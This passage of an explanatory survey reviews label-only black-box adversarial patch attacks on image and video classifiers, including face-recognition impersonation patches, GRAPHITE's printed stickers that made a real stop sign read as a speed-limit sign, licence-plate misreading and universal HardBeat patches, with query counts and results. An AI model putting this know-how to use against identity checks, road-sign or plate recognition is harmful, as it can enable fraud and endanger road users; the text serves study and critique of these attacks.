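| LFW | FaceNet | 6.56% | 1,055 | 12.38% | 1,035 |
| CelebA | ArcFace | 4.71% | 1,043 | 7.48% | 993 |
| CelebA | CosFace | 2.56% | 1,042 | 4.63% | 1,080 |
| CelebA | FaceNet | 3.21% | 1,129 | 7.17% | 1,058 |

The patches for face recognition are much smaller than those for ImageNet. The average impersonation against CosFace on CelebA needs a patch covering 4.63% of the picture, about the area of a square with sides a fifth of the picture's width. This may be partly because an impersonator only has to push one similarity score over a threshold, whereas a targeted attack on ImageNet has to make one label score higher than 999 others.

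The alignment of the faces probably helps too. Because DevoPatch copies pixels to the same place in the victim image, it should work best when the two pictures line up. Face recognition systems usually crop and align their pictures, so a rectangle around one person's eyes lands on the other person's eyes, where it also looks less out of place. Chen and colleagues note that these patches are relatively hard to notice because they consist of facial features.

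The query counts are again nearly constant, at 960 to 1,129, although the areas differ by a factor of almost five. The search probably stopped early here too. If so, the true minimum areas are even smaller. However, these results come from editing image files, so they apply to someone who uploads a picture to an identity check, but not directly to someone who stands in front of a camera with a piece of another person's face stuck on.

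### From one image to a video

*Efficient Decision-based Black-box Patch Attacks on Video Recognition* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) adapted the search to networks that classify the action in a short video clip, such as "surfing" or "billiards". Its method, STDE, fills the patches with pixels from a target video that the model already assigns to the class the attacker wants. Each frame of the clip has its own rectangle, which shows the same area of the corresponding frame in the target video.

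Most of the clips have 16 frames, so each candidate has 64 corner coordinates instead of four. STDE also adds a list of 16 zeros and ones to mark the keyframes, the only frames on which the patch appears. Each candidate therefore consists of 80 numbers, and the population normally has 15 candidates.

STDE starts much as DevoPatch does. It draws random rectangles and places them on randomly chosen keyframes, which make up 60% of the frames for an untargeted attack or 70% for a targeted one. If more than ten draws fail, it enlarges the rectangles to cover each keyframe completely, and if that fails too, it makes every frame a keyframe. The victim video has then become the target video, so STDE, like DevoPatch, is certain to start with a successful attack.

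STDE changes the corner coordinates with DevoPatch's formula. The keyframe lists contain only zeros and ones, so it combines them with logical operations:

new list = best list AND (list i OR list j)

A frame stays a keyframe only if it is one in the best candidate and in at least one of the two others. Take an invented clip of eight frames:

| | Keyframes |
|---|---|
| Best list | 1 0 1 1 0 1 0 1 |
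| List i | 1 1 0 1 0 0 0 1 |
| List j | 0 1 0 1 1 1 0 0 |
| i OR j | 1 1 0 1 1 1 0 1 |
| New list | 1 0 0 1 0 1 0 1 |

The new list has four keyframes, while the best list had five. This operation can remove keyframes but never add them, so it pushes the search towards fewer frames. A crossover step then switches one randomly chosen frame on or off in untargeted attacks, and two in targeted attacks, so a removed frame can return. The step also adds noise to the corners.

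Removing a keyframe can shrink the patch much faster than trimming its edges. If a patch of constant size appears on ten frames, dropping one frame cuts the total area by a tenth with a single query. Trimming one row from a rectangle 100 pixels high removes only a hundredth of that rectangle.

### Rewarding patches that overlap

Jiang and colleagues also changed the fitness. They subtract a reward for patches that cover the same position in several frames:

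fitness = changed values − λ × overlap, if the video gets the target label

As before, the fitness is infinite if the attack fails. To find the overlap, STDE counts how many frames have a patch at each pixel position, sets any count of 1 to zero, and adds up the rest. The weight λ is normally 1. The idea is that a network that tracks movement between frames will respond more to a steady window onto the target video than to pieces scattered around the picture.

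The size of the reward depends on what counts as a changed value. Taken literally, the formula counts each pixel's three colour values separately. A patched pixel then adds 3 to the fitness if its position is covered in only one frame and 2 if covered in several, so overlapping area adds a third less. If the formula counted whole pixels, the reward would cancel the penalty for area wherever patches overlap, and making them smaller there would not improve the fitness.

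In the supplement to *Efficient Decision-based Black-box Patch Attacks on Video Recognition*, the reward reduced the average targeted patch slightly, from 21.50% to 20.70% of the video, and made no difference to untargeted attacks. Doubling λ made both kinds of patch larger, which is consistent with the search then accepting extra area to gain overlap.

### Results on video

Jiang and colleagues tested three video networks on one clip from each class of two action-clip datasets, UCF-101 (101 classes) and Kinetics-400 (400 classes). Every attack succeeded. The areas in the table are shares of all the pixels in the clip, so a patch that covers 40% of half the frames counts as 20%. The last column gives the area of targeted patches when STDE searches only for the corners, without selecting keyframes.

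| Collection | Network | Untargeted area | Queries | Targeted area | Queries | Targeted area without keyframe selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCF-101 | C3D | 4.06% | 2,600 | 18.70% | 2,700 | 24.90% |
| UCF-101 | NL | 0.70% | 2,620 | 9.33% | 2,820 | 12.00% |
| UCF-101 | TPN | 3.64% | 2,730 | 9.41% | 2,850 | 10.90% |
| Kinetics-400 | C3D | 2.06% | 1,800 | 26.10% | 8,310 | 36.30% |
| Kinetics-400 | NL | 1.03% | 2,783 | 7.02% | 3,751 | 18.40% |
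| Kinetics-400 | TPN | 6.14% | 2,798 | 20.00% | 3,677 | 22.10% |

The averages are about 3% for untargeted attacks and 15% for targeted ones, compared with 10% to 15% and 24% to 26% for DevoPatch on single images. An attacker can therefore often change the label without altering most of the clip. The tasks and networks differ, so the comparison doesn't show that video networks are weaker in general. Target videos from YouTube worked about as well as clips from the same collection.

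The query counts for STDE and DevoPatch may not measure the same thing. Jiang and colleagues define theirs as the average number of queries over all videos, while DevoPatch's counts stop at the last improvement. STDE's counts include the queries it uses to build the first population.

Keyframe selection made the targeted patches smaller in all six cases, by between a tenth and three fifths. They shrank most for NL on Kinetics-400, the only case with 32-frame clips, which give the search more frames to drop. Targeted attacks also needed slightly fewer queries. In untargeted attacks, the patches shrank in five cases but grew from 3.47% to 3.64% in the sixth, TPN on UCF-101.

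Crossover mattered even more for targeted attacks. When Jiang and colleagues removed it, the search got stuck early and the area rose by a reported 20%. This fits the explanation for DevoPatch's early stops. Without random changes, STDE can only recombine what is already in its population, and the AND operation can never bring back a keyframe that the best candidate has lost.

A larger γ helped DevoPatch a lot but made STDE worse. On UCF-101 clips, raising STDE's γ from 1 to 4 increased the average patch size from 3.89% to 5.83% in untargeted attacks and from 20.70% to 26.20% in targeted ones, while the query counts hardly changed. The likely reason is that STDE changes many more coordinates at once. With γ = 4, DevoPatch moves four edges by several pixels, and there is a fair chance that the result is still a small rectangle that works. STDE moves 64 edges and also multiplies the noise by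 γ. Some of the rectangles will probably be badly placed, and STDE has to accept or reject all of them together.

A larger population still helped, though less than it did for DevoPatch. Going from 5 to 30 candidates reduced the patch area from 4.86% to 4.06% in untargeted attacks and from 22.0% to 19.8% in targeted attacks, where it also raised the query count from 2,640 to 4,850.

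## Cutting irregular shapes that survive changes of view

A sticker on a road sign has to keep fooling a classifier as a car approaches and the viewing angle and light change, whereas an image file has to fool it only once. DevoPatch trims its patches until they only just produce the wrong label for one picture, so they would probably stop working under these changes.

GRAPHITE searches for stickers that work from many viewpoints, again using only the predicted label. *Robust Physical Hard-Label Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2020) described the first version. Earlier sticker attacks on road signs had needed access to the network's internals and a mask drawn by hand. GRAPHITE needs one picture of the victim object and one of the target, such as a stop sign and a speed-limit sign. It overlays the speed-limit sign on the stop sign, removes pieces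 of the overlay while the network still predicts "speed limit" from enough viewpoints, and then adjusts the colours of the remaining pieces. The overlay covers only the stop sign because stickers can't be attached to the background.

### Trading size against robustness

A smaller mask usually works from fewer viewpoints. Feng and colleagues combine the two aims into one number:

minimise λ·|M| − TR(M, δ)

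TR(M, δ), the transform-robustness of the patched image, is the share of simulated views that get the target label. The weight λ sets how much robustness the attacker will give up for a smaller mask.

They set λ to 5, which is easiest to interpret if |M| is a share of the image. Cutting 16 of 1,024 pixels then improves the first term by 5 × 16/1,024 = 0.078, so the cut is worthwhile if it lowers transform-robustness by less than 7.8 percentage points. If |M| is a number of pixels, which is the literal reading of the formula, removing a single pixel outweighs losing all the robustness, and only a separate minimum on transform-robustness stops the cutting.

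Each simulated view combines several random changes. GRAPHITE turns the sign by up to 50 degrees to either side, varies the viewing distance, shifts the crop slightly, brightens or darkens the picture, and blurs the pasted part. It normally uses 100 such views for each measurement.

Transform-robustness changes gradually because the label flips at a different point in each view. Suppose an attacker slowly darkens one stroke of a pasted "3". In any single view, the label flips at one particular shade, and no other change of shade has a visible effect. But that shade is different in a dim view from the left than in a sunny view from the front. With 100 views, the label can flip at up to 100 different shades, so a slight darkening might move the number of views with a flipped label from 62 to 64.

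Feng and colleagues checked this by dividing the change in transform-robustness by the size of the colour change that caused it. Over three attacks on a stop sign, each measured with 1,000 views, the largest ratio was 0.056, meaning that a colour change of length 1 altered transform-robustness by at most 5.6 percentage points. This rules out large sudden jumps, at least for those attacks. It doesn't show that the attacker can always tell which direction to change the colours, because a completely flat function would also pass this test, with a ratio of zero.

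### Three designs that failed

Before the final design of GRAPHITE, Feng and colleagues tried to build the attack from existing parts. The three trial versions each ran a different attack on the image, used the estimated gradients to rank the pixels, restored the least important ones to their values in the victim image, and repeated. The table shows results for 90 pairs of victim and target signs, averaged over successful attacks only.

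| What each round tried to do | Successful pairs | Transform-robustness | Queries | Mask area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the nearest image with the target label | 90 | 1.5% | 920,000 | 24% |
| Find the nearest image with the target label in 80% of views | 81 | 80.0% | 1,959,000 | 59% |
| Raise transform-robustness directly | 81 | 97.9% | 5,500 | 97% |

Searching for the nearest image with the target label produces an image right at the decision boundary, so almost any change of view pushes it back across. Requiring 80% of the views to succeed solved that problem but wasted most of the information from the queries. The attack queried the model about many views but recorded only whether the success rate reached 80%, so it treated an image at 79% the same as one at 5%. The finished images had an average transform-robustness of 80.01%, with a standard deviation of only 0.11 points, because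 nothing rewarded the attack for going further.

The version that raised transform-robustness directly stalled when its estimated gradients fell to zero, probably because almost every view already succeeded and small colour changes no longer altered the number of successful views. Without gradients, the attack could not rank the pixels to choose which to remove.

A hand-drawn mask did not help either. Feng and colleagues took one from an earlier white-box attack on stop signs and filled it with the matching parts of the speed-limit sign. Fewer than 1% of the simulated views got the target label, so the label-only search had no usable starting point.

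These failures explain GRAPHITE's design. It measures transform-robustness directly, finds which pieces matter by removing them instead of estimating gradients, and changes the colours only after the mask is finished.

### Cutting the mask

GRAPHITE works on a coarse grid of 32 by 32 cells and stretches the result to the size of the image. It removes overlapping squares of 4 by 4 cells. On a 30-inch stop sign that filled the picture, each square would be just under 4 inches wide, large enough to cut from a printed sheet. Single cells would be harder to cut out, and removing one would rarely change the count.

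To estimate a heatmap, the attack cuts one square out of the full overlay, measures how far transform-robustness falls, and puts the square back. It does this for every square and sorts them from least to most important. If P is the list of squares and n the number of views, this takes

n·|P| queries.

Coarse reduction then removes many unimportant squares at once. A binary search tries cutting the list at its midpoint, checks whether the remaining squares still reach a transform-robustness of 85%, and moves the cut forwards or backwards accordingly. This takes only

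n·log|P| queries,

with the logarithm to base 2. If the full overlay doesn't reach 85%, every square stays on the list for now.

Fine reduction goes through the remaining list, L_c, one square at a time. It removes a square if this improves the combined objective and leaves transform-robustness at 65% or more, and it keeps the square otherwise. This takes up to

n·|L_c| queries.

For a hypothetical sign with 600 squares, of which 400 remain after the coarse reduction, the heatmap takes 60,000 queries, the binary search about 1,000 and the fine reduction 40,000. Nearly all of these queries test squares individually. The binary search uses few queries because ten tests are enough to search a list of 600.

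The heatmap measures each square with all the others in place, so a square may seem unimportant because its neighbours show the same part of a numeral, yet become essential once they are gone. Fine reduction catches this by testing each square again, but it is greedy and never puts a removed square back, even if a later cut shows that removing it was a mistake.

### Adjusting the colours

The last stage, which Feng and colleagues call boosting, keeps the mask fixed and changes the colours inside it to raise transform-robustness. The attack picks a random direction u, meaning a random combination of small colour changes with a total length of 1. It moves the colours a distance β that way and measures what happens:

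g = u · [TR(M, δ + βu) − TR(M, δ)] / β

If more views succeed, g points along u, and if fewer do, it points the opposite way. Averaging g over ten random directions gives a rough gradient, and the attack takes a step along it. (The published update subtracts the gradient, which would lower transform-robustness, so this is presumably a slip in the sign.)

Each step needs one measurement for the current colours and one for each of the ten directions. At 100 views per measurement, that is 1,100 queries, so the boosting budget of 20,000 queries allows about 18 steps.

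The attack tries only 180 directions over its eighteen steps, while a typical mask of 170 cells has 510 colour values. It can therefore improve the colours that came from the target sign but is unlikely to produce a new pattern.

The measurements are also noisy. At a transform-robustness of 80%, an estimate from 100 views has a standard error of 4 percentage points, and the difference between two independent estimates has a standard error of 5.7 points. This is about as large as the biggest change Feng and colleagues observed for a colour change of length 1, the length used in boosting. If the attack drew new views for every measurement, noise would often hide the effect of the colours. Using the same 100 views before and after each change would remove much of this noise.

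### Results for all pairs of traffic signs

Feng and colleagues tested GRAPHITE on a classifier for 43 kinds of traffic sign, which labels 97.7% of ordinary test pictures correctly. They attacked each kind of sign with every other kind as the target, for a total of 1,806 pairs. On average, the classifier gave the finished image the target label in 77.8% of the simulated views, the mask covered 16.6% of the picture, and the attack took 126,000 queries, which would cost about $300 at the price mentioned earlier.

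The 77.8% is an average transform-robustness, not a success rate, and results varied widely between signs. Results for individual pairs are available for ten of the signs, three of them triangular. For non-triangular victim signs, transform-robustness averaged 81% and the mask covered an average of 12% of the picture. For triangular victim signs, the averages were 61% and 28%.

GRAPHITE removed no squares in 14 of the 27 attacks on triangular signs. The overlay has to stay inside the sign's outline, and a round speed-limit sign doesn't fit inside a triangle. Many of these attacks therefore started with a transform-robustness too low to allow any cuts, and in three of the 14 it was still 0% at the end. Because GRAPHITE keeps the stickers on the sign, it isn't guaranteed to succeed, unlike DevoPatch.

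When Feng and colleagues allowed the mask to extend beyond the sign, average transform-robustness rose from 77.8% to 86.7% and the mask shrank from 16.6% to 14.4% of the picture. This took 149,000 queries. They also suggest shrinking the target sign to fit inside the victim, which would keep the stickers on the sign.

GRAPHITE also has a white-box version, which uses the network's gradients. On the same 90 pairs from the ten signs, it reached an average transform-robustness of 77.5% with masks covering 8.8% of the picture. The label-only version reached 75%, but its masks were almost twice as large.

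### Attacks with fewer queries

The heatmap roughly doubles the number of queries and improves the results only slightly, so few attackers would find it worthwhile. Feng and colleagues left it out and tested the squares in random order, which also made the binary search unnecessary. Over all 1,806 pairs, the average query count fell from 126,000 to 62,100. Transform-robustness fell by 1.4 points, to 76.4%, and the mask grew from 16.6% to 17.2% of the picture.

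An extreme version combined the random order with a single simulated view instead of 100. It took 572 queries on average, roughly a hundredth of 62,100, as expected with a hundredth of the views. It produced a working attack for 1,665 of the 1,806 pairs (92.2%), averaging 566 queries for the successful pairs.

These figures make the attack look far easier than it is, because they count any transform-robustness above zero as working. An image that gets the target label in one view out of 100 counts the same as one that gets it in all 100. The average transform-robustness over all pairs was 19.9%, which implies about 21.6% for the 1,665 pairs that count as successes, so a sign made this way would fool the classifier from roughly one viewpoint in five.

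Feng and colleagues point out that such a sign could still cause an accident in just the right conditions. But making a sign that works from most viewpoints takes 62,100 queries or more. They also tested between 10 and 100 views, and found that more views gave smaller masks and higher transform-robustness.

### Printed stickers on a real stop sign

Feng and colleagues printed the stickers for three attacks and put them on a real 30-inch stop sign. They took five photographs from each of 14 positions, at distances of 5 to 40 feet and angles of up to 45 degrees. They did this outdoors, indoors with the lights on, and indoors with the lights off. They also filmed the sign from a car driving towards it on a private lot and classified every tenth frame.

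| Target sign | Simulated views | Indoors, lights off | Indoors, lights on | Outdoors | Frames from the car |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit 30 km/h | 86% | 92.9% | 94.3% | 100% | 97.5% |
| Pedestrians | 79% | 97.1% | 85.7% | 100% | 82.1% |
| Turn left ahead | 80% | 55.7% | 55.7% | 0% | 19% |

The speed-limit and pedestrian stickers worked at least as well on the real sign as in simulation, which is good evidence that a label-only attacker can make stickers that still work when printed and seen from different views. Without stickers, the classifier recognised the stop sign in at least 95.7% of the photographs under each kind of lighting.

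The turn-left stickers did about as well in simulation as the pedestrian stickers but failed completely outdoors. Feng and colleagues, who report this attack in an appendix, trace the failure to a blue patch over the letter "P". The simulation changes the lighting by scaling each colour value to between 0 and 1 and raising it to a power. Since 0 and 1 stay the same at any power, pure blue looked identical in every simulated light. In reality, the printer did not reproduce the blue well, and sunlight changed it further. When the researchers darkened the outdoor photographs digitally, success rose from 0% to 52.9%.

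Transform-robustness therefore predicts real performance only for the kinds of change the simulation includes. An attacker would have to print the stickers and try them to discover a gap like this, because sending more queries can't reveal it. Three attacks on one stop sign are too few to show how often such gaps occur.

The tests also used a second network, an object detector, to find the stop sign in each photograph and crop it for the classifier. The detector usually found a stop sign despite the stickers. A car that took the label directly from such a detector might not be fooled, although the researchers did not design the stickers to fool the detector.

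Feng and colleagues also attacked OpenALPR, a program that reads licence plates, without using its confidence scores. They printed stickers for the frame around the plate and left the characters uncovered. The attack was untargeted, so any wrong reading counted as a success. The program misread one plate in 82.5% of the photographs and another in 67.5%. Readings of the second plate were wrong by only about one character on average, but even one wrong character could identify another car.

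### Keeping scattered pixels

SparseEvo also starts with a full overlay and uncovers the victim image, but it can keep any set of pixels, however scattered. *Query Efficient Decision Based Sparse Attacks Against Black-Box Deep Learning Models* (Vo, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2022) describes the attack, which uses a mask with a zero or one for every pixel and copies the colours from a target-class image. Like DevoPatch, SparseEvo keeps ten candidates. To make a new mask, it combines the best mask with two others. For each pixel, it randomly picks one of those two and keeps the pixel covered only if both that mask and the best mask cover it. It then uncovers another 0.1% of the covered pixels at random. The new candidate replaces the worst one if the model still returns the target label and the new image is closer in colour to the victim image than the worst candidate is.

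In targeted attacks on ResNet-50 with ImageNet pictures, the median mask covered 5.11% of the pixels after 10,000 queries and 0.76%, or about 380 pixels, after 20,000. The success rate rose from 48.5% to 99.1%. Vo and colleagues count an attack as successful only if its mask is below a size limit, so these rates depend on the size of the change, unlike DevoPatch's 100%.

SparseEvo's final masks are about thirty times smaller than DevoPatch's, but they take many more queries. In a test on 100 pairs of images, the average SparseEvo mask covered 63% of the picture after 1,000 queries and 26% after 4,000. DevoPatch averaged about 24% after 1,262 queries, though on a different network. A rectangle shrinks quickly because it has only four coordinates to adjust, while scattered pixels can reach a much smaller total area if the attacker can make enough queries. However, a few hundred single pixels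 would be hard to print as stickers, and blur or distance would probably erase them.

More recent work speeds up the removal. *RLGPA* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026) removes pixels in groups and trains a small network to choose the group size and the order of removal as the attack proceeds. Large groups work well early, when much of the overlay is unnecessary, but later they too often include pixels the attack needs. When limited to 0.5% of the image, its targeted attacks succeeded 75.5% of the time on ResNet-50 and 73.0% on a vision transformer, compared with 29.0% and 15.5% for SparseEvo. *SegPAR* (2026) extends label-only attacks on scattered pixels to networks that label every pixel of an image.

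### Removing noise region by region

*Decision-based Black-box Attack Against Vision Transformers via Patch-wise Adversarial Removal* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2021) applies a similar cutting procedure to noise that covers the whole image. The attack, Patch-wise Adversarial Removal (PAR), starts with enough random noise to cause a wrong label and divides the image into large squares. It removes the noise from the square that has the most and keeps the change if the label stays wrong. If the correct label returns, PAR restores the noise and leaves that square alone until it has tried the others. It then halves the size of the squares and repeats the process on the remaining noise.

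PAR ranks squares by the strength of their noise, which the attacker can calculate without querying the model, while GRAPHITE's heatmap takes 100 queries per square. An attacker could also try a ranking that needs no queries in GRAPHITE, for example by first removing the squares where the two signs look most alike. The gain would probably be small, since even a random order worked nearly as well as the heatmap.

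PAR tries to make the noise faint rather than confine it to a small area, so its results measure noise strength. On one vision transformer, it reduced the median noise strength from 40.5 to 4.3, while the Boundary Attack reached 8.0 with the same number of queries. Other attacks did better than PAR alone, and PAR was more useful as a first stage. The CAB attack reached 2.4 by itself and 1.2 when PAR had first removed the unnecessary noise.

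### Which label-only patch attack came first?

In 2023, Chen and colleagues described DevoPatch as the first study, to their knowledge, of patch attacks that use only the predicted label. They don't cite GRAPHITE, which had appeared about three years earlier. Tao and colleagues, who published their universal patch attack also in 2023, cite GRAPHITE as related work.

Whether the claim holds depends on what counts as a patch. Chen and colleagues define it as one continuous region, and exclude SparseEvo for that reason. GRAPHITE's mask can consist of several separate pieces, and Feng and colleagues distinguish it from attacks limited to a single patch, including when they test it against PatchGuard, a defence designed for such attacks. DevoPatch may therefore have been the first label-only attack to search for a single small rectangle, but GRAPHITE had already fooled a classifier by replacing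 a limited part of an image using labels alone, and had done so on a real road sign.

The two attacks also solve different problems, so their query counts are not directly comparable. DevoPatch looks for the smallest rectangle that works on one image file, and a targeted attack on ResNet-152 takes about 1,260 queries. GRAPHITE takes 126,000, but it uses 100 queries to measure each version of the stickers, so it also tests about 1,260 versions. Most of its extra queries go to checking each version from 100 viewpoints instead of one. The two totals match by coincidence, since the images and networks differ.

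## Building one patch for many images

DevoPatch and GRAPHITE make a patch for one victim image, so an attacker has to start again for each new image. A universal patch takes many queries to make, but can then be applied to new images without any more. Tao and colleagues allow HardBeat 50,000 queries per patch, about as many as DevoPatch needs for targeted attacks on 40 images, though the two methods were tested on very different images.

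HardBeat guides its search by the number of images whose predicted label a patch flips, and its query budget allows at most 500 measurements of this number on 100 images. With only ten images, an attacker could make 5,000 measurements, but each would have just eleven possible values, and the patch might not work on other images.

### Universal attacks before HardBeat

The first universal label-only attacks changed the whole image slightly. Hogan and Kailkhura (2018), in *Universal Decision-Based Black-Box Perturbations*, used yes-or-no replies to measure how strong a pattern had to be to change the labels of a chosen share of the images. The required strength usually changes smoothly with the pattern, so the attacker can alter the pattern a little and see whether the strength falls. They tested this untargeted attack only on a small network for CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten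 classes, and faint patterns changed most of the labels. They did not report the number of queries, but it was probably large because each measurement involves a binary search over many images.

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Decision-based Universal Adversarial Attack*, counted fooled images directly. In each round, their attack picks a diagonal stripe of pixels, tries adding it to the pattern and subtracting it from the pattern, and keeps whichever version changes more labels. They called it the first label-only universal attack, although Hogan and Kailkhura's had appeared two years earlier. A pattern made using 500 ImageNet pictures changed VGG16's labels for 77.4% of 10,000 other pictures. Testing both versions on all 500 pictures in each of up to 1,000 rounds could take a million queries.

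### Estimating a direction from yes-or-no replies

HardBeat builds on HopSkipJump (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, *HopSkipJumpAttack*, 2019), a single-image attack designed to use fewer queries than the Boundary Attack. HopSkipJump also uses information from failed steps, which the Boundary Attack discards.

It starts from an image that already gets the wanted label and repeats three steps:

1. A binary search between this image and the victim image finds a point just inside the decision boundary.
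2. The attack adds many small random changes, u₁ to u_B, to that point and queries the model about each. It uses the replies to estimate which direction leads away from the boundary, into the region with the wanted label.
3. It moves in that direction, halving the step until the result has the wanted label. The next binary search then brings the image closer to the victim.

The estimate in the second step is

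direction = 1/(B − 1) · Σ (r_b − r̄) · u_b

where r_b is 1 if change b got the wanted label and −1 if it did not, and r̄ is the average reply. Changes that succeed pull the estimate towards themselves, and changes that fail push it the opposite way. Subtracting the average gives the rarer reply more weight. If 90 of 100 changes succeed, r̄ is 0.8, so each success counts 0.2 and each failure −1.8. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright proved that, at the boundary, the expected estimate approaches the direction of the true gradient as the random changes get smaller.

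They compared the two attacks on 100 ImageNet images with ResNet-50. The table converts the attacks' median distances to a typical change per colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255.

| Queries | Boundary Attack, untargeted | HopSkipJump, untargeted | Boundary Attack, targeted | HopSkipJump, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 24 | 6.4 | 58 | 47 |
| 5,000 | 21 | 1.5 | 54 | 25 |
| 20,000 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 27 | 7.2 |

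Tao and colleagues adapted HopSkipJump to universal patches by restricting the changes to a small square and using a set of victim images. The adapted attack loses much of HopSkipJump's efficiency, which depends on testing random changes at the decision boundary, where successes and failures are both common. The attack can bring a single image to the boundary, but one patch pasted on 100 images can hardly put them all there at once. For an image far from the boundary, every random change gives the same result, so the attacker can't tell which changes help.

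The size of the random changes is also hard to choose, because colours inside a patch can change by any amount. Tao and colleagues found that large changes can overshoot a good patch, while small ones rarely alter any label.

### Where HardBeat puts the patch

HardBeat makes each patch for one pair of classes. For example, a patch might be meant to make a classifier label pictures of cats, and only cats, as "dog". The program that Tao and colleagues released takes a victim class and a target class as inputs. Its patches are therefore "universal" in a narrower sense than Brown and colleagues' patch, which made classifiers label pictures of all kinds as "toaster". To get every other CIFAR-10 class labeled "dog" with HardBeat, an attacker would need nine patches and up to 450,000 queries, and would have to know what each picture shows before choosing a patch.

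The main tests use a 7-by-7-pixel square on 32-by-32-pixel images, covering 4.79% of the picture. The square fits in 676 positions. Trying one pattern at each position on 100 images would take 67,600 queries, more than the whole budget, so HardBeat samples positions at random. After 70% of these trials, it tests only positions within two pixels of the best one so far, assuming that a patch that works in one place will probably work nearby. It then fixes the position and tries random changes to the colours, keeping those that change the predicted label of more images.

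HardBeat starts with mostly extreme colours. It draws each colour value evenly from −4 to 4, then sets anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1. Half of the values become 0, three eighths become 1, and an eighth fall in between. Tao and colleagues reasoned that a network may be less sensitive to the middle values that are common in ordinary photographs. In their comparison on CIFAR-10, extreme colours gave a high initial success rate more often than evenly distributed ones did.

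### Returning to earlier patches

A search that always continues from its latest patch can get stuck or lose a good patch it found earlier. Before each round, HardBeat therefore draws one of the four best patches so far, favouring those with higher success rates. If the drawn patch is at least as good as the current one, HardBeat switches to it. Otherwise, the probability of switching is the drawn patch's success rate divided by the current patch's. For example, HardBeat would switch from a patch with a 40% success rate to one with 30% with a probability of 75%.

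In up to half of the rounds, HardBeat also mixes the chosen patch with a second one:

new patch = α · first patch + (1 − α) · second patch

where α is a random number between 0 and 1. The second patch is the one with the highest product of success rate and similarity to the first. Two similar patches that both work well may lie on either side of a better one, and a search that moves in large steps could have jumped over it. Nothing guarantees that the mixture will be better, but making it takes no queries.

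### Why averaging the images fails

HardBeat then uses a version of HopSkipJump's formula to estimate, separately for each image, a direction in which to change the patch. Averaging these directions can fail because opposite directions cancel out. Suppose half of the cat pictures would flip to "dog" if a certain pixel became brighter, and the other half if it became darker. The average would leave the pixel unchanged and flip no pictures, whereas making it brighter would flip half of them.

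HardBeat avoids this by giving more weight to images that have recently improved. For each image, it calculates the average reply to the random changes, w, which runs from −1 if all failed to 1 if all succeeded. The difference from the previous round's average, d, determines the weight:

weight = e^d if d is above zero

weight = ln(d + 3) otherwise

If an image has improved to the point where every change succeeds, HardBeat divides its weight by 5, because images that already flip would otherwise drown out the rest. Here are four invented images:

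| Image | Previous average | New average | d | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.8 | −0.4 | +0.4 | e^0.4 = 1.49 |
| B | −0.4 | −0.8 | −0.4 | ln 2.6 = 0.96 |
| C | +0.6 | −0.6 | −1.2 | ln 1.8 = 0.59 |
| D | +0.6 | +1.0 | +0.4 | 1.49 / 5 = 0.30 |

If a step brightens a pixel, the images that benefit from the change improve and get more weight, so the search tends to keep brightening that pixel. On the cat-to-dog pair, the patch had a success rate of 20.9% with plain averaging and 80.1% with weighting.

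When every random change fails on an image, HardBeat averages the failed changes and moves the opposite way. This direction is close to random because the changes are random. The weights don't help, since an image that failed completely in both rounds has d = 0 and still gets a weight of ln 3, or 1.10, which is more than image B gets. When most images are in this state, the combined direction is mainly noise. Tao and colleagues found that HardBeat stayed near 0% on some pairs because none of its random changes produced the target label.

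Estimating directions also uses up the query budget quickly. With ten random changes per image, an invented but plausible number, one round on 100 images would take 1,000 queries, plus 100 to measure the new patch. The whole budget would allow about 45 rounds.

### Results on eight models

Tao and colleagues tested two networks on each of four collections: CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers, sorted by digit), STL-10 (ten classes of animals and vehicles) and GTSRB (43 kinds of German traffic sign). Each collection with ten classes has 90 pairs of victim and target. For the traffic signs, they drew 200 of the 1,806 pairs at random and halved both the number of images and the query budget. Each entry in the table gives the number of pairs with a success rate above 90%, then the number above 50%.

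| Collection | Network | Pairs | HardBeat | HopSkipJump | GRAPHITE | SparseEvo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet18 | 90 | 7 / 25 | 0 / 7 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG11 | 90 | 12 / 26 | 0 / 9 | 1 / 5 | 0 / 0 |
| SVHN | ResNet18 | 90 | 4 / 34 | 0 / 9 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 0 |
| SVHN | ResNet34 | 90 | 3 / 33 | 0 / 12 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 0 |
| STL-10 | GoogLeNet | 90 | 12 / 35 | 4 / 12 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 2 |
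| STL-10 | DenseNet121 | 90 | 3 / 21 | 0 / 6 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 3 |
| GTSRB | MobileNet_v2 | 200 | 8 / 38 | 4 / 12 | 1 / 4 | 0 / 10 |
| GTSRB | ResNet50 | 200 | 20 / 49 | 8 / 17 | 2 / 9 | 2 / 17 |

HardBeat is clearly the best of the four, but it usually fails to produce a reliable patch. Across all eight models, its patches flipped more than 90% of the images for 69 of 940 pairs (7%) and more than 50% for 261 pairs (28%). On CIFAR-10 with ResNet18, more than half of the patches flipped 30% of the images or fewer. A third of them flipped no more than 10%, the minimum that Tao and colleagues set for a successful attack on ten classes.

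An attacker who can choose the pair is much more likely to succeed. Most of the successful patches on that network had "car", "bird" or "cat" as the target, perhaps because the network recognises these classes partly by simple features such as a few colours. For the pairs with success rates near 0%, even a white-box attack had limited success, so the lack of access to scores is not the only obstacle.

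The success rates may be slightly higher than they would be on images the attacker has never seen. Tao and colleagues measure success on the whole test set, and they seem to have taken the images for making the patches from that same set. They used 50 traffic signs per class because some classes have fewer than 100 test images. For those classes, more than half of the test images may have been used to make the patch. This would raise the success rates of all four methods, so their ranking should still hold.

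Tao and colleagues also removed parts of HardBeat one at a time on CIFAR-10:

| Version | Pairs above 90% | Pairs above 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 7 | 25 |
| Without returning to earlier patches | 7 | 20 |
| Without mixing two patches | 3 | 14 |
| Without weighting the images | 2 | 9 |

Without the weights, HardBeat is only a little better than HopSkipJump, which had seven pairs above 50%, so most of HardBeat's advantage depends on how it combines the images. A plain evolutionary search, which also keeps earlier patches but does not estimate directions, had four pairs above 50% and none above 90%.

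### Why pieces of a target-class image do badly

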